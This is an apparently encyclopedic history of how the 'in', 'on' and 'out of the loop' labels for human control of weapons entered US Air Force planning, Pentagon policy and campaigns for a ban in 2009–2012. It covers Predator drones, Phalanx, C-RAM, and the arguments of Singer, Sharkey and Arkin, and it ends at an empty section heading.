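# How the in-, on- and out-of-the-loop categories entered weapons policy and advocacy, 2009–2012

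## The loop terms, the weapons they described and who used them

The terms human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop classify weapons by the part a person plays in an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on that person's command. With a human on the loop, the weapon can pick a target and fire by itself, while the person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon picks a target and fires with no human involvement. The wording comes from control engineering and is far older than 2009. "Man in the Loop", a volume Smith (1967) wrote for NASA in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, covers how much of the steering to leave to the pilot.

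Between 2009 and 2012 the labels entered the debate about the future of armed robots. The US Air Force used them in a plan for unmanned aircraft in May 2009. A small group of scholars and campaigners adopted them, and on 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into the three groups and asked governments for a ban. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued its own policy, which covers many of the same weapons but does not contain the word "loop", so it is debatable whether the two schemes match.

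### One engagement, step by step

The U.S. Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force Chief of Staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The definitions below follow *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the service's guidance on choosing what to strike.

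Suppose a drone crew is watching a road, and a truck carrying a rocket launcher turns onto it. A sensor picks up the truck (find). The crew and the analysts supporting them identify it and locate it precisely enough to attack (fix). They keep it in view (track), and if they lose it, they have to fix it again, or perhaps even find it again. Selection happens in the next step (target). Staff decide what effect they want and which weapon to use, check the truck against the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, estimate the damage to whatever is nearby, and obtain approval to attack. This can be the longest step. Someone then confirms that the truck is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who fires (engage). Finally, the crew checks whether the shot had the effect they wanted (assess).

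The loop terms mostly describe a person's role between the selection of a target and firing, and they differ in what happens if that person does nothing. A weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, while one with a human on the loop fires anyway. When the human is out of the loop, nobody has a role once the weapon is running. Scholars still use the terms this way. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) treats "on the loop" as the ability to override a machine's action, and *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual meaning as a human who could intervene but does not have to.

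A weapon still has a human in the loop if software finds a truck, identifies it and gives a person a finished recommendation, as long as that person must approve it. The labels also don't indicate how long the person has to decide or how much of the scene they can see.

Everyday speech adds to the confusion, because keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. Wilson and colleagues distinguish an information loop, which carries news to a person, from a control loop, which carries instructions back to the machine. They conclude that describing a human as in, on or next to the loop does little to explain who controls what. They mainly criticise the use of these terms for decision software of the kind that hospitals and banks use, which has no real loop because nothing returns to the starting point. Their objection is weaker for weapons. A gun that tracks a missile, fires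 and checks again is a loop in the engineer's original sense, so it at least makes sense to ask where the human stands in it.

### Drones and automatic guns

The best-known unmanned weapons of the period were the Predator and the larger Reaper, which the United States flew over Afghanistan and elsewhere. "Unmanned" means only that nobody is aboard. The U.S. Air Force's *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)* says that a pilot and a sensor operator flew the Predator from a ground control station, over a direct radio link or, beyond the horizon, by satellite. The Reaper's basic crew is also two people, a pilot and a crew member who operates the sensors and weapons.

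Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* reported that in 2012 these aircraft depended on a person for the final decision to fire, so they had a human in the loop. An armed drone shortens the engagement because the aircraft that finds a target can also shoot at it. Finding and fixing may happen almost at once, and according to Air Force doctrine, approval may then come without lengthy coordination, but a person still has to give the command. The Air Force has since retired the Predator, and its *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) fact sheet still lists the Reaper as a remotely piloted aircraft.

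Phalanx, an older and very different machine, is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past everything else. The Navy first installed it in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file, Phalanx automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a threat and then checks whether it has killed it, which is nearly the whole engagement sequence without a human step. A crew that had to discuss each target before approving it would respond too late. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so about twenty seconds of continuous fire would empty it.

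C-RAM (Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar) is the land version. The US-led command in Iraq sent an urgent request in June 2004. The warning equipment arrived in February 2005, and the gun went to one base that May, according to the Pentagon test office's report *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*. Kenney (2012) described the sequence for the Army in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*. Several layers of sensors detect the incoming round, and a human operator certifies the target. An alarm gives soldiers a few seconds to take cover, and the gun then fires hundreds of rounds to blow up the munition in midair. The gun's rounds explode at a certain altitude to reduce injuries on the ground.

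Lawrence (2009), in *C-RAM Soldiers scan Basra skies for hostile rockets*, described one such operator, a private on the night shift in Basra. After six months of silent shifts, his equipment began to beep. He acquired and tracked the rockets within seconds, then sounded the general alarm.

If "certifying" means that the gun does not fire until the operator agrees, then C-RAM has a human in the loop. But the account given by Peter W. Singer, a writer on military robots whom Human Rights Watch quoted, puts the operator barely on the loop. According to Singer, people make their decisions mainly when they program the machine. During an attack the operator has only a veto, with half a second to use it, and few operators want to challenge the machine's judgment.

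Kenney's short feature does not describe the firing procedure in detail, so it is not enough to show that Singer was wrong. The time available may matter more than the label anyway. As Human Rights Watch pointed out, the operator has to certify almost instantly for the gun to hit the round in time, and someone with half a second to respond is in much the same position whether the task is to agree or to object. Human Rights Watch put Phalanx and C-RAM under a separate heading, automatic weapons defense systems, and treated them as a step towards autonomy.

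There was no agreed example of an out-of-the-loop weapon in service, so much of the argument was about future weapons. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, though some experts expected them within twenty to thirty years.

### Who used the terms

The US Air Force flew the Predators and Reapers, and its leaders signed the 2009 plan. The Office of the Secretary of Defense is the civilian Pentagon staff that makes policy for all the US armed services. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed its November 2012 policy.

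Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation that investigates abuses and campaigns on weapons, produced *Losing Humanity* with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield, England, in 2009. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) already referred to "man in the loop" systems. The founders did not treat the phrase as a guarantee of safety, and they wanted governments to discuss limits on the range and armament of those systems as well as a prohibition on autonomous ones.

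The UN weapons convention, formally the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, is a treaty under which states negotiate limits on particular arms. ICRAC reported on an informal meeting of experts held under it in Geneva in May 2014. The International Committee of the Red Cross promotes respect for the laws of war. By 2021 it was arguing for effective human supervision of autonomous weapons and for a ban on those that target people. *Meaningful human command* (2023) summarises this position.

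### What a roadmap, a report and a directive can do

These organisations used their terms in documents with very different authority, so a label that has no effect in one document can delay a weapons programme in another.

The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009; the Flight Plan) is a roadmap that combines a technology forecast with a list of tasks. The Secretary of the Air Force and the Chief of Staff both signed it, and some of its tasks had dates, such as forming two squadrons of small drones by fiscal year 2010. But the planners called it a "living document" that they would update as technologies were proven, and they promised even the immediate tasks only "if funding and resources can be identified". The Flight Plan lists "man on the loop" among ten planning assumptions, as another name for supervisory control. Designers did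 not have to make weapons fit this description, and the Air Force left the amount of human input in each kind of mission to policy, law and doctrine.

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic asked all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, by treaty and in national law, and asked roboticists to write themselves a code of conduct. The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is important to their argument because the report's definitions identify what they want banned. But an advocacy report has no legal force, so the line binds nobody until a government adopts it.

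The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is an internal directive that sets department policy and assigns duties to individual offices. It allows certain uses of certain classes of weapon to go through the ordinary approval process. Anything else needs approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before fielding. The directive's definitions therefore help determine whose approval a programme manager must obtain.

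Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* pointed out that the order does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which had also played an active part in drone strikes. Because the order is not a statute, the Department of Defense can rewrite it, and did so in January 2023, when its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text.

The effect of labeling a ship's gun like Phalanx depends on who applies the label. An Air Force planner can write that the gun has a man on the loop without any consequence for the gun. If a campaigner writes the same, the label bears on whether governments should prohibit the gun. When Pentagon officials place it in one of the directive's classes, that class and the gun's intended use determine how hard it will be to build and field.

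### Timeline, May 2009 to April 2013

- 18 May 2009: The US Air Force dates its Flight Plan, which looks ahead to 2047.
- September 2009: Altmann, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow found ICRAC in Sheffield and call for talks on arms control for military robots.
- October 2010: A majority at an experts' workshop in Berlin endorses a statement that at least one human being must answer for any decision to use force. It calls for a prohibition on armed autonomous robots.
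- March 2012: Article 36, a British campaign group, calls for a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons. It was the first non-governmental organisation to do so, according to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*; the Berlin statement had come from individual experts.
- 19 November 2012: Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic publish *Losing Humanity*.
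- 21 November 2012: The Department of Defense issues the directive. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, writes six days later on ICRAC's website that the department released it quietly, while news of the Human Rights Watch report was still spreading, and that it made the United States the first country with an official policy on such weapons.
- 15 April 2013: Human Rights Watch publishes its review of the directive and pairs the Pentagon's classes with its own.
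- 22–23 April 2013: Activists launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. About 65 campaigners from 30 organisations attend the opening conference, according to Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013). In the launch statement from Human Rights Watch (2013), its arms director, Steve Goose, says that a human should always be "in-the-loop" for decisions on the battlefield.

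## The Air Force view: humans move from in the loop to on the loop

In the Flight Plan, the US Air Force used the loop terms to describe how the work of drone crews would change by 2047. The loop is the decision cycle that American officers call OODA (observe, orient, decide and act). The planners expected computers to take part in every step and eventually to complete the whole cycle in microseconds or nanoseconds. They wrote that people would increasingly move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" and "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

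In the next sentence of the plan, the planners wrote that they expected artificial intelligence to let aircraft make combat decisions, within legal and policy limits, without necessarily needing human input. They meant that a machine might one day decide to attack while a person watched. Without that sentence, "certain decisions" might have meant only choices of route or altitude.

The planning assumption about a "man on the loop" required a robust control network with backups, because a supervisor on another continent cannot stop an aircraft that has lost contact.

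### Fewer pilots for more aircraft

Staffing was the planners' most urgent problem. The number of Predator patrols had grown by more than 520 percent since the start of the war on terror, and the Air Force was about 100 pilots short for its larger drones. It wanted more than 1,100 crews within three to five years. Each pilot could control only one aircraft, even during the several hours a day it could spend flying to or from its patrol area.

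The planners' remedy was multi-aircraft control. With more automation and better displays, one pilot and four sensor operators could handle up to four aircraft at once, though only in "benign operations". The planners expected this, together with changes to training and organisation, to cut the number of operators on transit flights by up to 40 percent.

In the slide presentation *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*, Colonel Eric Mathewson, who directed the Air Force's drone task force, first calculated how automation reduces the number of operators needed for harbour cranes. A conventional port has four operators for each crane, while an automated port has one operator for six cranes, a 24-fold gain in cranes per operator. He then did a similar calculation for 50 patrols, each of which keeps one Reaper on station around the clock.

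| Arrangement | Pilots per patrol | Total pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, one pilot per aircraft | 10, plus 70 pilots for aircraft in transit | 570 |
| 2012, multi-aircraft control | 5, with no extra pilots for transit | 250 |
| No date, half the patrols automated | 5 for each of 25 patrols, plus 25 pilots who monitor the other 25 | 150 |

The slide gives the final saving as 64 percent, although its totals work out at 74 percent. The last row is the most relevant to the loop terms, because the 25 extra pilots only monitor. In the first row, ten pilots keep one seat filled day and night. At that rate, 25 monitors would fill two or three seats, and each person on duty would watch about ten aircraft. Mathewson did not assign attacks to the automated patrols, and one supervisor probably could not follow ten possible targets as closely as a Predator crew follows a single truck.

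The planners described multi-aircraft control as automation "with man in the loop". A pilot can let software do the flying and still give every command to fire. The shortage of pilots is therefore a good reason for aircraft to fly themselves but a weak reason for them to choose targets, since most of the work is watching. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009) reports that Predators spent 6,000 hours tracking Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a leader of al Qaeda in Iraq, and that two F-16s then took six minutes to deliver their bombs. Automating the watching would have saved thousands of hours of work, compared with a few minutes at most for automating the decision to strike.

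### Decisions faster than people can make them

The argument for letting a machine decide to fire is mainly about speed. Suppose two armed drones meet, and one of them has to wait for a pilot to approve each shot. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a signal, and a satellite link adds further delay. The drone that can decide for itself may have fired by then. The Flight Plan describes this as replacing the OODA loop with a straight line from perceiving to acting. The planners thought adversaries were seeking automation for their own drones, and called the shorter path critical for countering them.

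Commanders already wanted faster attacks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, aircrews received new targets after takeoff about 20 percent of the time in the 1991 Gulf War and more than 90 percent of the time in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The magazine also described a demand to complete the targeting cycle within minutes.

The planners applied the speed argument to air combat in general. It is strongest for defending against fast weapons, as when a gun like Phalanx has to hit a missile that is almost at the ship, and it may also be strong for fights between drones. It is much weaker for the strikes that Predators and Reapers were carrying out in 2009, because a drone crew watching a road usually has more time, and a missile does not fly any faster when a computer chooses its target in a microsecond. The planners' assessment of the threat from other countries' drones is in a classified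 annex, so outsiders could not judge how soon the Air Force would face an opponent that fast.

### Links that an enemy can jam

An enemy can jam the satellite signal between a drone and its pilot, intercept it or use it to locate the sender, and networks can also fail on their own. The planners warned that drones relied heavily on GPS for position and timing, and that its weak signal is easy to jam. In 2009 the data links of the Predator and Reaper were not encrypted.

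Satellite capacity was also short. The planners expected to fly up to 81 patrols in fiscal year 2016, of which 43 would still depend on commercial satellites, at a cost of about $27.5 million a year. More capable aircraft would ease the shortage. For example, if drones could keep formation and avoid collisions by themselves, only one in the group would need a link during some parts of a flight.

A drone's link to its pilot can fail, so it is sensible to want a drone that can then continue its mission, or at least come home, on its own. But this is hard to reconcile with keeping a human on the loop. Jamming that cuts off the pilot's commands also cuts off the supervisor's veto, so nobody could supervise the drone when its autonomy would be most useful.

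The planners saw at least part of this difficulty. They wanted better satellites and encrypted links, but they also wanted the Air Force to keep crewed aircraft that could threaten strategic targets if the links were unreliable or if leaders lacked "the political will to use autonomous strikes". That wording implies that a drone might attack without a working link if leaders allowed it, though the planners did not propose this as policy.

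### What leaders had to settle first

Under the Flight Plan, political and military leaders had to resolve several legal and ethical questions before machines could have the authority to make lethal decisions. They had to decide whether a machine should have this ability at all, when it could use it, who would be responsible for mistakes and what limits to impose. The planners singled out nuclear strike as a mission for which the technology might be ready before the safeguards were. Even when describing the final phase, they began by assuming that legal and policy decisions would allow it.

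If leaders approved some autonomy, commanders would still set its level for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of a mission, much as they already set rules of engagement for their troops. A commander might let a group of drones search an area on their own but require a human command for every shot, then let them fire under supervision when enemy aircraft approached. People would monitor the operation and could instantly override the system or change its level of autonomy. The Air Force would increase its trust in drones step by step, until it trusted them nearly as much as it trusted the people who flew the same missions.

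This is a serious answer to the worry that planners wanted to hand killing over to machines. It also means the loop terms describe an aircraft's current setting, because the same aircraft could have a human in the loop in the morning and on the loop in the afternoon. The terms are therefore awkward for sorting weapons into permanent classes.

Speed weakens the override as a safeguard. If a drone perceives and acts within microseconds, it will have fired before a supervisor has noticed the target. The supervisor can stop the next attack or call off the mission, but cannot prevent the first mistake. The override works as the planners describe only if the machine waits long enough for a person to use it, and that wait removes much of the gain in speed.

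The planners wanted the ethical discussions and policy decisions to take place in the near term, so that the technology would not develop without guidance. Yet the plan's main list of immediate actions, which they said was not comprehensive, sets deadlines for simulators, automatic landing, encrypted links and a policy on civil airspace but has nothing on these questions. Their timeline also puts the policy item labelled "Autonomy" in the last phase.

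### Two named positions and a direction of travel

The Air Force planned to reach that last phase in steps. In fiscal years 2009 and 2010 it would work on multi-aircraft control and change its training and organisation. Up to 2015 it would replace proprietary systems with common standards, so that companies could compete to supply parts and engineers could add automation piece by piece. Between 2015 and 2025 drones would gain access to civil airspace and fly in formation with crewed aircraft. From 2025 to 2047 the Air Force would pursue "full autonomy", which included swarms, automatic refuelling, automated maintenance and automatic target engagement.

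The planners expected one pilot to direct a swarm of many aircraft, which would fly to an area, avoid one another and divide the work among themselves. Few operators would fly an aircraft themselves. Some of the skill needed to win an air battle would move to software developers, who could program new tactics at any time, and the swarm could also learn from experience. The planners called the result "a revolution in the roles of humans in air warfare".

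In their discussion of autonomy, the Air Force planners named two positions, in the loop and on the loop, and forecast that people would move from the first to the second. They did not use the three-way scheme that campaigners later used. They wrote that even in the final phase, "full autonomy", people would keep the ability to change the level of autonomy. In the later terminology, that puts the human on the loop rather than out of it, provided that the link works and the supervisor has time to act.

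The plan has no term for a human out of the loop, but it includes cases that fit the description. An autonomous strike by a drone that has lost its link would leave humans out of the loop, and so, for practical purposes, would a swarm that outran its supervisor. The planners had no label for these cases because they were describing what they wanted crews to do, and here a person would have no part in the attack. Human Rights Watch, which later used the plan as evidence of where the military was heading, had a different purpose and needed a name for this situation.

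### What other military planners called it

US military planners already knew the terms "in the loop" and "out of the loop". While the Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35, was still in development, Colonel Mike Leahy managed a combat drone programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Experts*, Leahy said that unmanned did not mean autonomous, and that a human battle manager would always be in the loop to select and attack targets.

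In 2003 Project Alpha, a small team at US Joint Forces Command, gave a study a much bolder title, "Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop". Robotic Nation's *Robots on the Battlefield* (2003), a blog post with extracts from an article about the study, described robots that could replace people in many or even most combat functions. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, reported that the team thought networked autonomous robots might be the norm by 2025. The team also wanted a Pentagon office to coordinate the armed services' work on them.

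The study is hard to find. A librarian at the US Naval War College (2014) identified it as Report 03-10 but could not find a copy in the Pentagon's technical archive, and Joint Forces Command had closed by then. The title shows that "out of the loop" was an open ambition for at least one military team six years before the Flight Plan, and nine years before campaigners used the phrase to name something they wanted prohibited. It does not establish that the team wanted machines to choose their own targets, because an army can replace soldiers with robots and still have someone elsewhere approve each shot.

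The Air Force could use "on the loop" to describe people who no longer command each action but remain involved. This role falls between those described in Leahy's promise and Project Alpha's title.

The Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009), dated a month before the Flight Plan, discussed the same change without the middle term, "on the loop". It covered drones, ground robots and unmanned vessels. It predicted that future drones would fight other aircraft and attack air defences, and that computers would carry out many parts of the firing sequence. But it said the decision to fire would stay under a human operator's full control for "a significant period into the future", and was unlikely to be automated until officials had thoroughly examined the legal and safety concerns and the rules of engagement.

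The two documents are compatible, because both postpone the decision on lethal autonomy without setting a date, but they give quite different impressions. The department's planners started from the operator's control over firing, which in practice means a human in the loop, and treated automating that decision as a distant exception, whereas the Air Force's planners described a future in which machines could decide and then listed the conditions for getting there.

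By October 2011, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* had combined the Air Force's main reasons for more autonomy in a single sentence. It calls for more autonomy to reduce the manpower burden and the reliance on constant high-speed links, and to shorten "decision loop cycle time". The loop in that sentence is something to speed up, and the wording does not place a person in, on or out of it.

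Researchers had their own vocabulary. *Autonomy PSC Roadmap Brief* (Junker, 2011), a presentation to the Pentagon's science and technology managers, used a scale that runs from direct control through explicit programming to loose supervision. One goal was to reduce human control to defining the mission. This is close to where the Air Force was heading, but a scale allows for many intermediate degrees of supervision, which the move from "in" to "on" the loop hides.

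The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, went furthest in denying that humans would be removed. In a July 2012 report, it urged the Pentagon to use autonomy more aggressively, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Defense Science Boards Urges Greater Autonomy for Military Unmanned Systems* (2012). It also stressed that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". If that is true by definition, no weapon could have a human out of the loop. But such supervision might mean no more than planning the mission and switching the machine on, so it is unclear whether anyone could stop a particular attack.

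### The news coverage of July 2009 and the plan's successor

Air Force leaders approved the Flight Plan on 23 June 2009, and the service publicised it in July. The US Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009) named multi-aircraft control as one of the capabilities that would revolutionise drone operations. The announcement did not mention machines that decide to attack.

Officers were equally careful at a Pentagon news conference on 23 July, which Gilmore covered for the military's own press service in *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*. General William Fraser, the vice chief of staff, told reporters that the aircraft were unmanned in name only, because airmen took part in every step. Lieutenant General David Deptula compared drones with the crewed aircraft of the 1920s and thought replacing fighter planes and their pilots was a long way off. Mathewson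 described the plan as a set of "concepts and possibilities" that would change over time, but his slides, like the plan, included automatic target engagement in the timeline.

On 28 July, Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* described a drone that could fly over a target and decide whether to attack without human intervention. The technology site credited PC World for the story and mentioned that people would monitor the drone and could override it. But it left out the legal and ethical questions that leaders had to resolve first, and said the Air Force planned to operate such drones by 2047. Engadget did not make up the capability, but it presented a conditional forecast as a commitment.

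Michael Isherwood, a retired Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, was more sympathetic to the plan but understood it in much the same way. In December, he wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine that drones would fly as wingmen to crewed aircraft and carry out autonomous tasks, including the use of weapons. He quoted Daniel Leaf, a retired lieutenant general, who wanted a mix of crewed and unmanned aircraft so that the United States would keep "a human stake in the lethal business of war". For Leaf, the safeguard was that some people would still fly into combat, which is a separate issue from whether someone on the ground can override a drone.

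In February 2014 the US Air Force's *RPA Vector* superseded the Flight Plan. RPA stands for "remotely piloted aircraft", the Air Force's name for its larger drones. *RPA Vector* kept the assumption that the service would need robust and redundant control networks, but dropped the reference to "man on the loop" from it. Its main statement on autonomy does not use "in the loop" or "on the loop" either.

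They kept the argument about speed and illustrated it with a modern fighter. The aircraft is too unstable for a pilot to control unaided, so a computer makes constant small corrections while the pilot flies the mission. They wrote that this kind of autonomy changes how people work but does not replace them. The example is reassuring but limited, because a computer that keeps an aircraft stable does not choose whom to attack.

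The near-term plans were also more modest. A single crew could control several aircraft only in a permissive environment, without lethal effects, and if the targets did not move. For the longer term, the planners thought it technically possible that autonomous systems would "independently select and attack targets". As in 2009, they wanted the Air Force and the Pentagon to address legal and ethical concerns first, and they added moral concerns and minimum safeguards. The wording on target selection was closer than in 2009 to that of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which defines an autonomous weapon system by its ability to select and engage targets.

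## Scholars and early campaigners: humans are leaving the loop, 2009–2012

The Air Force planners expected people to move from in the loop to on the loop over several decades. Peter W. Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, thought much of this move had already happened. He made the case in *In the Loop?* (Singer 2009) in January, four months before the date on the Flight Plan, using material from his book *Wired for War*. Over the next three years, a few roboticists, philosophers and lawyers, and one United Nations investigator, argued about what should follow. Several of them made little use of the loop terms, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did not exist yet.

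### A promise with exceptions

Singer wrote that when robots that fire on their own came up, military people tended to change the subject or say that humans would always be in the loop. Noah Shachtman, who edited Wired magazine's military coverage, thought they repeated the line so often that it sounded like brainwashing. Singer countered that "in the loop" had come to mean much less than it once did.

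His main example was Aegis, a computer system that has defended US warships against missiles and aircraft since the 1980s. It has four modes. In the semi-automatic mode, the crew works with the system to judge when to shoot and at what. In "automatic special", people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In the automatic mode, the operators still receive the data, but the system works without their input. In "casualty" mode, it does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. The crew can override Aegis in every mode, so an official could have said that a human was in the loop in all four. Under the later definitions, the semi-automatic mode has a human in the loop and the other three have a human on it.

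On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was flying a steady course and broadcasting a signal that identified it as civilian. But the computer displayed it with an icon that made it look like an F-14 fighter, and none of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew challenged the display. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries classified two allied aircraft as Iraqi rockets. Their crews had a few seconds to decide and did not overrule the machines, which shot both aircraft down.

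Singer concluded that in both cases the people in the loop had held only a veto, which they were unwilling to use. This conclusion fits the Patriots better than the Vincennes. By his own account, Aegis was in the mode that gave it the least autonomy, and the crew authorised the shot, which killed 290 people. In the later terms, a human was in the loop. So the Vincennes case is better evidence that people defer to computers than that they had lost the power to decide. It also counts against the hope that requiring a human command will be enough.

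Singer also described how exceptions that each sound reasonable weaken the promise. Two of the reasons for them, saving staff and the risk of jamming, also appear in the Flight Plan. To save staff, the Army planned to have two soldiers supervise ten ground robots, though the robots would still have needed permission to fire. Snipers are another reason. Some companies had already built robots that pointed a laser at anyone who shot at them, and one officer observed that a machine that can hit a target with a laser range finder can also hit it with a bullet. People tend to accept a robot that only returns fire more easily than one that starts the shooting.

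This is a slippery-slope argument, and the evidence for it is uneven. Singer could point to a 2007 Army request for proposals for "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention", and to other military studies from 2004 to 2008. But funding research does not commit an army to fielding the result, and the Pentagon's April 2009 roadmap still left the decision to fire to a human operator. Singer had stronger evidence for his claims about weapons already in service.

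### Half a second to object

C-RAM was one of those weapons. Its operator had half a second to veto, according to Singer's *War Machines*, an article in *Scientific American* in July 2010. Reacting to a signal takes about half of that time, which leaves too little to consider whether the object on the radar might be friendly.

According to Singer, C-RAM reportedly once mistook a US Army helicopter for an enemy target because of a programming error, but nobody was hurt. During a training exercise in South Africa in 2007, a similar anti-aircraft gun that was supposed to fire into the sky levelled its barrel and fired in a circle, killing nine soldiers before it ran out of ammunition. Singer gave no source for the half-second, and the real figure must vary with the range and speed of the incoming round, but even two or three seconds would leave little time for checking.

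Singer argued that people who promised a human "in the loop" were using the term for a job that had shrunk to a veto. The Air Force planners called much the same job "on the loop" and presented it as a plan for the future.

Giving the operator more time might not solve the problem, because people tend to trust an automated system even when there is evidence that it is wrong. The Vincennes crew followed the computer despite having information that contradicted it. This tendency is called automation bias, and Human Rights Watch later used the term to explain why the supervision of such guns might be ineffective.

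Peter Asaro, a philosopher and one of ICRAC's founders, wrote a 2009 article about what he called the moral user. He proposed that engineers study how people make ethical decisions and design controls that help them, rather than try to build robots that make those decisions themselves. A ship's display designed on this principle might have put the airliner's civilian signal next to the fighter icon. The phrase "in the loop" indicates only that a human gives the command, while Asaro's approach also considers how design can make that command better or worse.

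### Whether a machine can recognise a civilian

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, argued on technical grounds against letting machines choose targets. He first explained that "autonomous" means something less impressive than it sounds. In the definition that Human Rights Watch quotes, an automatic robot, such as an arm that paints cars, repeats a fixed sequence in a structured setting. An autonomous robot works in an open setting and uses its sensors to adjust its movements, but a program still controls it. So when an autonomous weapon "decides" to attack someone, its program has matched sensor readings to a description of a target.

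Sharkey argued that nobody could describe a civilian adequately to a machine. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. A sensor can detect a human shape or a warm body, but treaty law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer no features to specify. Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, so the same person can be a lawful target in the morning and not in the afternoon. Soldiers rely on common sense and their reading of other people's intentions.

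Singer illustrated the difficulty with a man carrying an AK-47. An unmanned system may be able to spot him from more than a kilometre away and tell from the rifle's heat whether he has fired it recently, but it is much harder to know whether he is an insurgent, a member of an allied militia or a shopkeeper. Singer added that human soldiers find this hard too, which weakens the example as an argument against machines in particular.

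Sharkey had a similar objection about proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians. He considered it an easy problem to choose a bomb that will do less damage to the house next door, because a computer can help with that calculation. The hard problem, he argued, is deciding whether the target is worth the expected deaths, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit.

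The part of Sharkey's case that relied on the limits of sensors and software at the time is dated, because image recognition has since improved enormously. But better cameras do not supply the missing definition of a civilian or a unit for measuring proportionality.

Sharkey did not dispute the Air Force's point about speed. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) quotes him as writing in 2012 that armed robots would change the pace of battle dramatically, and that keeping a human in control of targeting might not be militarily advantageous. The planners saw this as a reason to develop autonomous weapons, while Sharkey saw it as a reason to agree on limits, since no army would want to be the only one that waited for a human.

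### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that robots might come to obey the laws of war better than people do, although not perfectly. He compared robots with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. Soldiers get frightened, angry and tired, and some take revenge, while a robot feels neither fear nor anger. Arkin cited a US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

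His design, which he set out in a 2009 book, includes an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The governor collects what the robot knows about the target, the surroundings and the mission.
2. It compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
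3. It checks whether the robot's orders actually require it to attack this target. If they do not, the governor also blocks the attack.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and protected buildings and looks for a weapon or firing position that would reduce it. If the harm is still too great for the military value of the target, the robot does not fire.

Arkin's team tested this in simulation. One scenario resembled a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, in which a drone found Taliban fighters gathered at a cemetery. The fighters were enemy combatants, but the cemetery was a protected site, so in the simulation the governor withheld permission to fire.

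Sharkey's objection applies to the first step. If the robot has mistaken a shopkeeper for a fighter, the governor relies on false information and may approve an unlawful attack. The cemetery is easy to identify because someone can mark it on a map in advance.

Arkin's best reply is that a robot can wait to see whether a man will shoot, because only hardware is at risk, whereas a soldier who waits may be killed. The robot can move closer, or even let itself be shot at to find out who is hostile. This is an advantage when the robot is alone on a street, but it helps less when the man is aiming at someone else, who may die while the robot waits.

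Arkin also accepted that a machine could not do everything, and he placed the "gut check" that soldiers use in ethical dilemmas outside the scope of autonomous systems. The US Army's guide for soldiers describes how to handle such dilemmas, for example when a car approaches a checkpoint at high speed two days after a suicide bombing. Soldiers identify the problem and the relevant rules, then test each possible action against those rules, its likely effects and the circumstances. They also do the gut check, asking whether the action feels right. In *Understanding “the Loop”* (2013), William Marra and Sonia McNeil, two recent law graduates, thought that software might handle everything except the gut check.

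Arkin's argument relied little on the loop terms. He judged a weapon by how often it would break the law, and by that test a robot with no human involvement could be better than a soldier with a rifle.

### Thurnher's limits on lethal robots

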